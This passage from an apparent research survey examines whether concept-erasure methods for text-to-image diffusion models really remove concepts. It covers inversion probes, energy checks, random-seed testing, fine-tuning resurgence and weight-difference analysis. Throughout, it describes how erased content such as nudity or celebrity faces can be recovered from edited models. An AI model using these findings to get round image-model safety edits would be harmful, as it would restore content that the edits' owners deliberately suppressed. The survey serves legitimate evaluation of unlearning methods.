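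Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured how far the scores were from those of ordinary noise. They did this for the erased pictures $E$ and for a reference set $R$ of photographs without the concept, and took the ratio:

$$d=\frac{\text{EMD}(E,\text{noise})}{\text{EMD}(R,\text{noise})}.$$

EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much one distribution of scores would have to shift to match another. A ratio near 1 means the starting noises for churches are about as ordinary as those for other photographs. Successful erasure should give a much higher ratio.

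The figures in the table come from the appendices of the preprint *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024). PSNR measures how closely two pictures agree pixel by pixel. A value of 28.7 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 9 brightness levels out of 255.

| Model | Church: detected | PSNR | Ratio | Garbage truck: detected | PSNR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 28.71 | 2.06 | 82% | 28.97 | 1.98 |
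| ESD | 96% | 28.76 | 2.00 | 84% | 28.93 | 1.86 |
| SPM | 96% | 28.74 | 2.01 | 82% | 28.95 | 1.94 |
| AdvUnlearn | 96% | 28.71 | 2.02 | 82% | 28.97 | 1.98 |
| Scissorhands | 96% | 28.71 | 2.17 | 86% | 29.01 | 1.05 |

Every edited model reproduced the churches about as well as the original did. For Van Gogh, the ESD model reached 27.27 decibels and the original 27.61, and a detector recognised the style in 88% of each model's pictures. The highest ratio for any method and concept was about 2.5, for parachutes erased with ESD, but the original model's ratio for parachutes was already 2.17.

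The starting noises for churches and garbage trucks have scores closer to those for other photographs than to those of ordinary noise, but the scores for Van Gogh are closer to ordinary noise in both the original and edited models. Rusanovsky and colleagues plot the scores for only one edited model, which had nudity erased. Its average scores were 24,400 for pictures of the erased concept and 24,900 for the reference photographs, both more than twelve standard deviations above ordinary noise.

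They also found several starting noises for the same picture by beginning each search from a different, unrelated photograph. The reconstructions of churches were worse, at about 23 decibels. ESD's ratio for churches was 4.47, compared with 2.94 for the original model, and its ratio for Van Gogh was 6.57, compared with 4.89. ESD may therefore have made these pictures somewhat less likely, but this experiment used only five pictures per concept.

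To check whether inversion can reproduce any picture at all, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result. The reconstruction reached only 15 decibels. The score was 23,050 for the intact church, about two standard deviations below ordinary noise, and 23,890 for the shuffled version, about seven above. So the content of a picture affects how well a trained model can reconstruct it.

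None of these comparisons includes a network that lacks the concept of a church. The edited models may have similar figures to the original because the edits left the concept intact, or because almost any network would give such figures.

### A network that has learned nothing

In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inverted pictures with an empty prompt, which still passes through cross-attention but contains nothing about the erased concept. They found that standard inversion failed with the concept's name because the edited model steered away from the concept, and failed with an empty prompt because errors accumulated. Rusanovsky and colleagues succeeded with captions, so the failure with the concept's name may have had as much to do with the approximation in standard inversion as with the edit.

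TINA replaces the shortcut with a search. At each step it adjusts $z_t$ until putting it into the right-hand side of the inversion equation gives back the same $z_t$, which mathematicians call a fixed point. The search minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{fp}}(z_t)=\left\|p_t\,z_{t-1}+q_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)-z_t\right\|_2^2,$$

where $\varnothing$ is the encoding of the empty prompt. If the edited model then regenerated the concept from the starting noise, Xiang and colleagues counted this as "definitive proof that the visual knowledge persists".

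A few months later, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *TINA+* that this was not proof. They ran the same procedures on an untrained denoiser with random weights, using 50 target pictures for each of two concepts.

| Procedure on the untrained denoiser | Van Gogh detected | Taylor Swift detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion, empty prompt | 48% | 86% |
| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA, starting from a partly noised latent | 28% | 60% |
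| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

An untrained network contains no information about what Taylor Swift looks like, so everything recognisable in these pictures came from the targets. TINA's more accurate inversion produced more false positives. This control serves the same purpose as the random features in SAE-Audit's tests, and the probe usually succeeded here even though the network held no knowledge of the concept.

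To see why, suppose a denoiser always predicts zero noise. The inversion equation becomes $z_t=p_tz_{t-1}$, so inversion only shrinks the church's latent a little at each step. Running the sampler forwards enlarges it by the same factors and recovers the church exactly. More generally, inversion requires only that each step be reversible, which holds for any smooth denoiser if the steps are small enough. The starting noise has as many components as the picture's latent and can carry all of its information. A learned token embedding, by comparison, can supply only what fits in 768 numbers.

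### Checking the energy of the path

The zero-predicting denoiser also suggests a way to catch such cases, because a shrunken church is far too short a vector to pass for noise. During training, the latent at step $t$ is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. Xiang and colleagues call its squared length the latent energy. The noise is independent of the picture, so the cross term averages zero, and the squared length of the noise averages $D$. This gives an expected energy of

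$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D,$$

with variance

$$v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2 .$$

The check expresses the difference between actual and expected energy in standard deviations:

$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} .$$

If a picture's latent has an energy of 12,000, then at a step where $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ the noised latent has an expected energy of 6,000 + 8,192 = 14,192, with a standard deviation of about 142. The zero-predicting denoiser instead halves the energy to 6,000, which is about 58 standard deviations too low.

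The untrained network behaved much the same way. Its energy fell along the path when it should have risen, and $r_t$ quickly became extremely negative. On the original Stable Diffusion, the energy stayed reasonably close to the expected curve.

TINA+ builds the check into the search by penalising any latent whose energy is more than ten standard deviations too low. It also skips the first, nearly noise-free steps, where the score is unstable, by mixing real noise into the picture's latent and starting the inversion there. The third row of the table shows that this change isn't enough by itself. With the energy penalty added, the untrained network returned pictures so degraded that the detectors found neither concept in any of them.

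### Recovery after twelve erasure methods

Xiang and colleagues then applied TINA+ to models edited with twelve erasure methods, testing at most eight methods for any one concept. The original model had generated the target pictures. The table includes UnlearnDiff, the attack that searches for prompts, for comparison.

| Erasure method | Church: TINA+ | UnlearnDiff | Garbage truck: TINA+ | UnlearnDiff | Van Gogh: TINA+ | UnlearnDiff |
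|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 92% | 98% | 90% | 100% | 70% | 56% |
| SPM | 90% | 94% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 88% |
| ESD | 90% | 66% | 74% | 32% | 60% | 32% |
| EraseDiff | 94% | 50% | 76% | 46% | – | – |
| SalUn | 90% | 68% | 78% | 36% | – | – |
| Scissorhands | 90% | 4% | 84% | 6% | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 8% | 80% | 8% | 68% | 2% |
| STEREO | 78% | 10% | 66% | 6% | 46% | 0% |

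The Van Gogh tests also covered Concept Ablation, MACE and RECE, each with a recovery rate of 72%. UCE, the twelfth method, appears only in the nudity test, where TINA+ succeeded in 97% of cases. The result also held for PixArt, a model with a different architecture that uses a transformer as its denoiser. After an ESD edit, ordinary prompts produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 cases.

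For churches, TINA+ succeeds in 90% to 94% of cases against every erasure method except STEREO, while UnlearnDiff's success rate ranges from 4% to 98% depending on the method. TINA+'s uniform rates could mean that these methods all block prompts and leave the same visual knowledge in place, or that its success depends mainly on the target picture. The results don't include a rate for the original model on the same pictures, which would show whether 90% is the most the procedure can reach.

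The twelve methods also don't include gradient ascent, which would be the most useful one to add because it came closest to destroying the concept in the tests by Lu and colleagues. If TINA+ recovered 90% of churches after gradient ascent as well, either the concept would have survived without any other probe detecting it, or TINA+ must be able to produce churches from a model that no longer has the concept.

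For further evidence, Xiang and colleagues examined activations in ESD models, each with one of four objects erased. They ran each model with an empty prompt from the 50 starting noises TINA+ had found for its erased object, and recorded the activations in the middle of the U-Net. They then plotted the noises and the activations with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in two dimensions. The starting noises for the four objects were thoroughly mixed, but the activations formed a separate cluster for each object.

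They read this as a sign that the starting noises activate surviving representations. But each object had its own edited model, so the four clusters may reflect differences between the models rather than between objects such as churches and garbage trucks. Passing all 200 starting noises through a single edited model would remove this ambiguity.

### What the check lets through

Xiang and colleagues present the energy check as a weak criterion, meant to exclude paths that are grossly incompatible with diffusion. The check is one-sided, and its margin of ten standard deviations is generous. At the last step, that margin is about 1,800, or 11% of the expected energy.

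A more basic limitation is that energy measures only length. A denoiser could simply predict a fixed multiple of whatever latent it receives, with a different multiple at each step. Such a denoiser encodes nothing about images, and inversion with it only rescales the latent. Yet for a given picture, one can choose the multiples so that the energy equals the expected value at every step. With the numbers above, the starting noise would be the church's latent enlarged by 17%. It would have exactly the length of typical noise, and the sampler would shrink it back into the same church.

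This path passes the energy check perfectly, so passing the check doesn't show that a model has learned anything about churches. The full TINA+ procedure is somewhat stricter. It mixes in noise at the start, which this denoiser couldn't remove, so the result would be a grainy church. A denoiser trained on other pictures could probably remove that noise.

A model trained on everything except churches is the more realistic worry. It would have learned how latents gain and lose energy, and how walls, windows and sky look, so it might well pass the check and return a good church. A model trained without the concept would therefore be a much harder control to pass than an untrained network, which is the easiest. Neither *TINA+* nor *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* includes such a model.

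The likelihood measure from 2025 has the same weakness, because it also depends only on length. The ratio is even less reliable than the scores behind it. In an untrained network, the starting noises for churches and for everyday photographs would probably all be far too short, which would put the ratio close to 1. Rusanovsky and colleagues' reasoning would then imply that the untrained network contains a memory of churches.

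Still, the reported raw scores don't look like those of an untrained network. A collapsed path would end near the zero vector's score of 15,000, but the published scores are between 23,000 and 25,000. The 2025 result is therefore probably not the artefact that *TINA+* uncovered. It shows that editing barely changed how the model reconstructs pictures of churches. We can't conclude that the model still stores churches, because nobody has shown that losing them would change the result.

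### Ordinary prompts and other random starts

A starting noise can have an ordinary likelihood and still be one that nobody would ever draw, just as a particular sequence of a thousand coin flips is as likely as any other but will almost certainly never come up. The share of all starting noises that lead to the concept is what matters to users, and one can estimate it by trying many noises drawn at random.

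Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) did this with 200 prompts for nudity in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*. They generated one image per prompt from a fixed starting noise, as many evaluations do, and then 20 more from other random starts. The last column covers only prompts whose first image contained no nudity.

| Model | Nudity, fixed start | Nudity, 20 random starts | Nudity, random starts, prompts that had passed |
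|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0% | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 35.5% | 33.5% | 25% |
| MACE | 30.5% | 30.9% | 22% |
| ESD | 14.0% | 12.8% | 7% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 12.3% | 4% |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that tests with fixed starting noise create an illusion of safety. The first two columns hardly differ for most methods, so a single start per prompt estimates the average failure rate quite well. But it can make an individual prompt look safer than it is. After an ESD edit, prompts that have passed once still produce nudity in 7% of further images. If every such prompt had this rate, about 77% of them would fail at least once in 20 further images. The actual share is lower because some prompts are much safer than others.

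This probe supplies no information about the target beyond the name in the prompt. The random starts are independent of any picture and are not optimised, and the detector runs only on finished images. Whatever appears must therefore come from the edited model, though the model could still have assembled it from parts. This makes a 7% rate here stronger evidence that the ability survives than a 90% rate from inversion. Failing to find the concept is weaker evidence that it is gone, because any finite sample can miss concepts that appear only from very rare starts, as Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge.

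For each object class, they report results from 500 random starts. After an ESD edit, churches appeared in 2.6% of images and garbage trucks in 1.2%. At the rate for churches, 24 independent starts would produce at least one church about 47% of the time. Lu and colleagues allowed 24 attempts, which may explain much of the recovery they found when adding noise during sampling. The UCE figures for both objects match those that Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues published in 2023, so they are probably not new measurements.

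Komaei Koma and colleagues suspect that concepts survive at some starts because erasure methods train on randomly drawn noise, only part of which still leads to the concept. They therefore generate images from several starts at each training step, score them with a classifier, and train mostly on those that still show the concept. Over the 4,000 images from random starts, this reduced failures from 510 to 201 for ESD and from 491 to 60 for ACE. For erased objects, the average failure rate fell from 1.2% to 1.0% with ESD but rose slightly with the other three methods tested. With one of those, RECELER, the rate for churches rose from 0.4% to 4.4%.

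## What fine-tuning and weight differences reveal

The probes described so far leave the edited model's weights unchanged. Researchers have also looked for evidence in the weights. Some train the edited model a little further and check whether the concept comes back, which is known as relearning. Others subtract the original weights from the edited ones and examine the difference.

### Training on the target

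Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant*, applied two relearning probes to Stable Diffusion 1.4 models edited with ESD and UCE. The first reverses ESD's training. Given the prompt "a photo of a church", the edited model learns to predict

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon(z_t,t,c^*)+s\left[\epsilon(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,t)\right],$$

where $c$ encodes that prompt and $c^*$ a more general one, such as "a photo of a building". ESD subtracts the bracket to move away from churches, and this probe adds it to move back towards them. Training takes about 200 steps.

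The second probe uses DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject. It fine-tunes the denoiser for 500 steps on a few pictures of the target and links the target to a rare word. A second loss on pictures of a broader class, such as dogs, limits the damage to everything else the model has learned.

An image classifier then checked for ten objects, including churches and garbage trucks:

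| Edited model | Object | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Church | 77.00% | 4.75% | 74.50% | 40.50% |
| ESD | Garbage truck | 78.75% | 0.00% | 77.75% | 41.00% |
| ESD | Average of ten | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | Church | 77.00% | 25.00% | 76.00% | 78.50% |
| UCE | Garbage truck | 78.75% | 11.00% | 36.75% | 88.00% |
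| UCE | Average of ten | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

(The text of the paper gives 59.03% for reversed ESD on the UCE models, but the ten individual results average 48.80%.)

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. They may be right, but both probes supply a lot of information about the target. DreamBooth gets it from pictures, and the reversed ESD probe gets it from a model's noise predictions. The paper doesn't make clear which model that is. In one passage, Liu and Zhang describe the signals as coming from within the erased model. But in an ESD model that had met its training target, the bracketed term would point away from churches, so adding it would strengthen the erasure. The nearly complete recovery of the ESD models therefore suggests that the predictions came from the original model, in which case the probe retrained the edited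 model on exactly what the edit had removed.

The DreamBooth figures also depend on more than what the edited model retained. After UCE and then DreamBooth, the model produced garbage trucks more often than the original model did, probably because the training pictures showed typical ones. For golf balls, the rate fell from 68.5% after erasure to 15.0% after DreamBooth, so DreamBooth can also hide an ability that the edited model still had.

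The results for painters' styles are harder to interpret. Reversing ESD raised the CLIP similarity for Van Gogh from 0.055 to 0.191, about the same as the original model's 0.189. DreamBooth raised it to 0.492 for Van Gogh and to 0.971 for Caravaggio, for which the original model scored 0.226. Liu and Zhang take such scores to mean that fine-tuning restored some styles beyond their original level. But images from an unedited Stable Diffusion model usually score only about 0.3 against their own prompts, so 0.971 more likely reflects a measurement problem than an exceptionally close match to Caravaggio's style.

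### How fast a model learns something new

DreamBooth is designed to teach models new subjects, so we would expect it to work to some extent even on a model that had never been trained on images of churches. We therefore need to test whether the edited model learns churches *faster* than such a model would. This requires a baseline for learning speed, much like the retrained classifiers that served as a reference for linear probes.

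To test whether an edit removed the concept of a church, one could train a small model without churches, fine-tune it and the edited model on the same pictures of churches, and record how often each draws a church after every hundred steps. If the edited model reached 40% after 100 steps and the other model needed 1,000, the edit had probably left much of the concept in place. If both needed 500, one could infer little from the relearning about what the edit had left. Both models should also be able to draw the same related concepts, because a model that can draw cathedrals and chapels has less to learn about churches. General damage from the edit could also slow relearning and make a surviving concept look newly learned.

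Liu and Zhang do not include such a baseline. Both of their probes restored the cassette player in less than seven minutes on a single graphics card, but without a baseline we can't tell whether that is fast. The cassette player is also a poor choice for this test, since the classifier recognised it in only 6.75% of the original model's images.

Under their formal criterion, an erasure was not genuine if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives the target a probability above zero. The criterion does not define "small", and a model trained without images of churches could also fail it after a few steps of DreamBooth. It therefore doesn't distinguish relearning a concept from learning it for the first time.

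### Training on other pictures

The baseline matters much less if the training pictures don't show the target. A model can't learn what a ship looks like from pictures of trout, so if fine-tuning on trout brings ships back, the edited model must already have had the knowledge needed to draw them.

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, were among the first to report this effect, which they call concept resurgence. They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In one experiment, they erased cars, ships and birds together, then fine-tuned the models for 1,000 steps on a few dozen pictures of other things, such as trout, roses and lobsters. In another, they erased 100 celebrities and fine-tuned the models on 250 pictures of ten others. The table shows how often ordinary prompts produced the erased concepts before and after fine-tuning.

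| Erasure method | Objects: before | After | Celebrities: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| Scissorhands | 39.9% | 99.9% | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SDD | 0.0% | 35.5% | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| SalUn | 83.1% | 91.3% | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning on other pictures almost completely reversed the erasure of objects by ESD and EraseDiff. SalUn's result for objects means little, because it had not reliably erased them before the fine-tuning.

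The training images were less clearly "unrelated" in the celebrity experiment than in the object experiment, because they were portraits of other famous people. Training on them could well help restore the general link between a name and a portrait, but it can't teach the model a particular person's face, which the detector had to recognise. The celebrity results are therefore strong evidence of surviving knowledge, perhaps stronger than the object results, since a model might assemble an object from parts. They show that the edited model had kept enough detail to reproduce each face, though not that it had stored each face intact.

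Suriyakumar and colleagues also found resurgence when the prompt didn't name the erased concept. After they fine-tuned a MACE model with cars and four other classes erased, a prompt for an airplane produced a car. ESD, UCE and SDD models sometimes made similar mistakes.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, using ten training concepts that ranged from closely to distantly related to the erased one. When the erased concept was golf balls, these included golf clubs, driving ranges, yoga mats and piano keyboards. They generated 50 pictures for each concept with a newer model and used a classifier to remove any that contained a golf ball, since a picture of a golf course can easily include one. They then fine-tuned each edited model on the ten concepts in turn.

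| Erasure method | Golf ball: before | After four concepts | After all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0% | 35% | 46% |
| ESD-u | 0% | 34% | 54% |
| MACE | 0% | 11% | 15% |
| UCE | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Receler | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The results after four concepts would be especially valuable if those concepts were the least similar to the target, but the paper says in one passage that training started with the least similar concepts and in another that it started with the most similar. If the first four were all about golf, the pictures showed grass, tees and clubs, though not the ball itself. For Van Gogh, the rate rose from 8% to 44% with ESD-u, but all ten training concepts were artistic styles, including Impressionism and Expressionism, and some resemble his work.

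Neither Suriyakumar and colleagues nor George and colleagues include a learning-speed baseline. Their results depend less on such a baseline, but it would still help with related concepts, because a model that had never seen a Van Gogh might also move towards his style after training on other Post-Impressionists.

### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

A single matrix is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose $W'$ is an edited matrix, and fine-tuning uses one input $x$, say the encoding of "cathedral", with the desired output $y$. Gradient descent on the squared error, run until the error disappears, gives

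$$W''=W'+\frac{(y-W'x)\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}.$$

The output for "church", with encoding $c$, therefore changes by

$$W''c-W'c=\frac{x^{\top}c}{\|x\|^2}\,(y-W'x).$$

This is zero if the two encodings are orthogonal, or if the edit left the output for cathedrals unchanged. Otherwise, repairing cathedrals also partly repairs churches.

In the earlier two-dimensional example of UCE, erasing $c=(1,0)$ without a preserve list shrank its output to (0.09, 0) and damaged the output for the related word at (0.6, 0.8). Training only on the related word until its old output returns raises the erased word's output to (0.42, 0). If the preserve list already protected the related word, the same training raises the erased word's output only from (0.13, 0) to (0.17, 0), because there is little to repair.

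This may be part of why UCE resists such training so well in the experiments, since it explicitly protects the concepts on its preserve list. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that mapping the target directly to a more general concept and confining the edit to cross-attention also help. To check whether the fine-tuning had simply missed the edited layers, they trained only the cross-attention layers of UCE models and still found erased celebrities in at most 0.4% of images.

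A concept erased with UCE may still be in the model even if unrelated training doesn't bring it back. In tests by Lu and colleagues, learned embeddings usually restored it. A concept's return after unrelated training is good evidence that the model's knowledge of it survived, but failure to return is only weak evidence of loss.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a linear diffusion model. They conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever the fine-tuning gradients overlap with the erased concept. Their lower bound for the part of the gradient that lies in the erased subspace is

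$$\left\|P_C\nabla_W\mathcal L_t\right\|_F\ge 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}\left(P_SP_CP_S\right).$$

$P_C$ projects onto the erased subspace, $P_S$ projects onto the subspace of the fine-tuning gradients, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue is zero if the subspace of the fine-tuning gradients contains any direction orthogonal to the erased concept, which it almost certainly does in practice. The bound then guarantees only that the gradient is at least zero, so the experiments are much better evidence for the effect than the theorem is.

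A later paper, *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026), also treats the effect as real, describing it as a weakness shared by current methods. It proposes an additional erasure step that restricts weight updates to directions orthogonal to the activations of the concepts to be retained. In the one-matrix example, training on a retained concept $x$ can't reverse a change that affects only inputs orthogonal to $x$.

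### Reading the target from the weight difference

Relearning tests what a model can still do after a little more training, while the difference between the original and edited weights can show which concept the editor targeted. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACER, which looks for the words that best explain this difference without generating any images.

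For each changed matrix, TRACER computes the difference and its Gram matrix:

$$\Delta W=W'-W,\qquad M=\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W .$$

The Gram matrix shows which inputs the edit affects most. For a unit vector $x$, $x^{\top}Mx$ is the squared length of the change the edit makes to the output for that input. Matrices that take the same kind of input have Gram matrices of the same size, even if their outputs differ in length, so TRACER can rescale the Gram matrices and add them. The sum $G$ is called the edit's footprint. UCE's change for a single word has rank one, so its footprint contains only one direction. If the edit protects all directions equally, this is the direction of the erased word's encoding.

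Some edited layers don't receive the text encoding directly. For those layers, TRACER runs each candidate word through the network, records the activations that reach the layer, and builds a separate footprint. It can also dampen directions that most words share, so that common features of language don't dominate the ranking.

The coverage of a set of words $S$ is the share of the footprint that their vectors explain:

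$$\phi(S)=\frac{\text{tr}\left(P_SGP_S\right)}{\text{tr}(G)} .$$

$P_S$ projects onto the space spanned by the vectors for the words in $S$, and the trace $\text{tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose an editor has erased "church" and "truck", and the footprint is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 0, so its trace is 5. The table also includes "chapel", which the editor did not target.

| Word | Vector | Coverage alone | Added after "church" |
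|---|---|---|---|
| church | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | – |
| truck | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| chapel | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.29 | 0.00 |

TRACER picks one word at a time and recalculates the coverage that each remaining word would add. If it ranked words by coverage alone, "chapel" would come second because it resembles "church", even though "chapel" explains nothing more once "church" is in the set and "truck" is the better choice. Without the recalculation, TRACER found only 56.4% of the targets in ESD models with five erased concepts, compared with 100% for the full method. It estimates how many concepts the editor erased by finding the point where the best remaining word no longer stands out clearly from the others.

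Deng and colleagues counted a result as correct only if TRACER named every erased concept and no others. Their standard vocabulary for objects had 1,000 entries. A dash means they did not test that number of concepts, usually because the erasure method no longer worked reliably.

| Model | Erasure method | One concept | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ESD | 100% | 100% | 94% | – |
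| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | UCE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | STEREO | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | UCE | 100% | 100% | 94% | – |
| FLUX.1 | EraseAnything | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| CogVideoX-5B (video) | VideoEraser | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| CogVideoX-5B (video) | Refusal | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B (video) | VideoEraser | 100% | 90% | – | – |
| Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B (video) | Refusal | 100% | 100% | – | – |

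The results for painters' styles were similar, and the lowest was 92%, for ten styles erased with ESD. The video tests covered only two erasure methods and at most three concepts at a time, but they suggest that the footprint isn't specific to image models. Deng and colleagues left out facial identities because the methods they tried also damaged other content, so the weight changes would have reflected that damage too.

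A more obvious approach than TRACER is to generate images of each candidate concept before and after erasure, then rank the candidates by how much of the concept the images lose. For ESD models with five erased objects, this approach found only 16.2% of the targets, even when given how many there were, while TRACER found all of them. Erasure often damages related concepts too, so it is hard to tell from the images which concept the editor meant to remove. The weight difference distinguishes the target from related concepts much better.

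### A footprint without a concept

None of this shows that the edited model still contains the concept. The Gram matrix stays the same if the sign of the weight change is reversed:

$$(-\Delta W)^{\top}(-\Delta W)=\Delta W^{\top}\Delta W .$$

TRACER identifies which inputs a model handles differently after an edit, but not what the model can now do with them. An edit that made a model better at drawing churches could therefore produce the same TRACER result as one that removed them.

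The footprint would also remain after a perfect erasure. If the response to "church" contained all of a model's information about churches, setting it to zero would erase the concept completely, but the difference from the original weights would still identify "church" as the erased concept.

The results for STEREO fit this reading. Learned embeddings rarely recovered the concepts it had erased, but TRACER correctly identified the erased objects every time, whether there were one or three, as it did after UCE. Gradient ascent would be an even better test, but Deng and colleagues did not include it.

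The TRACER paper also reports no results for models fine-tuned without erasing anything. TRACER's stopping rule always returns at least one word, so it would output a target for those models too. Testing them would show whether erasure leaves a different footprint from ordinary training on the same subject.

The footprint exists only in the comparison between the edited and original weights, so it is not a residual representation. Computing it requires both models, and anyone who has both can already generate churches with the original.
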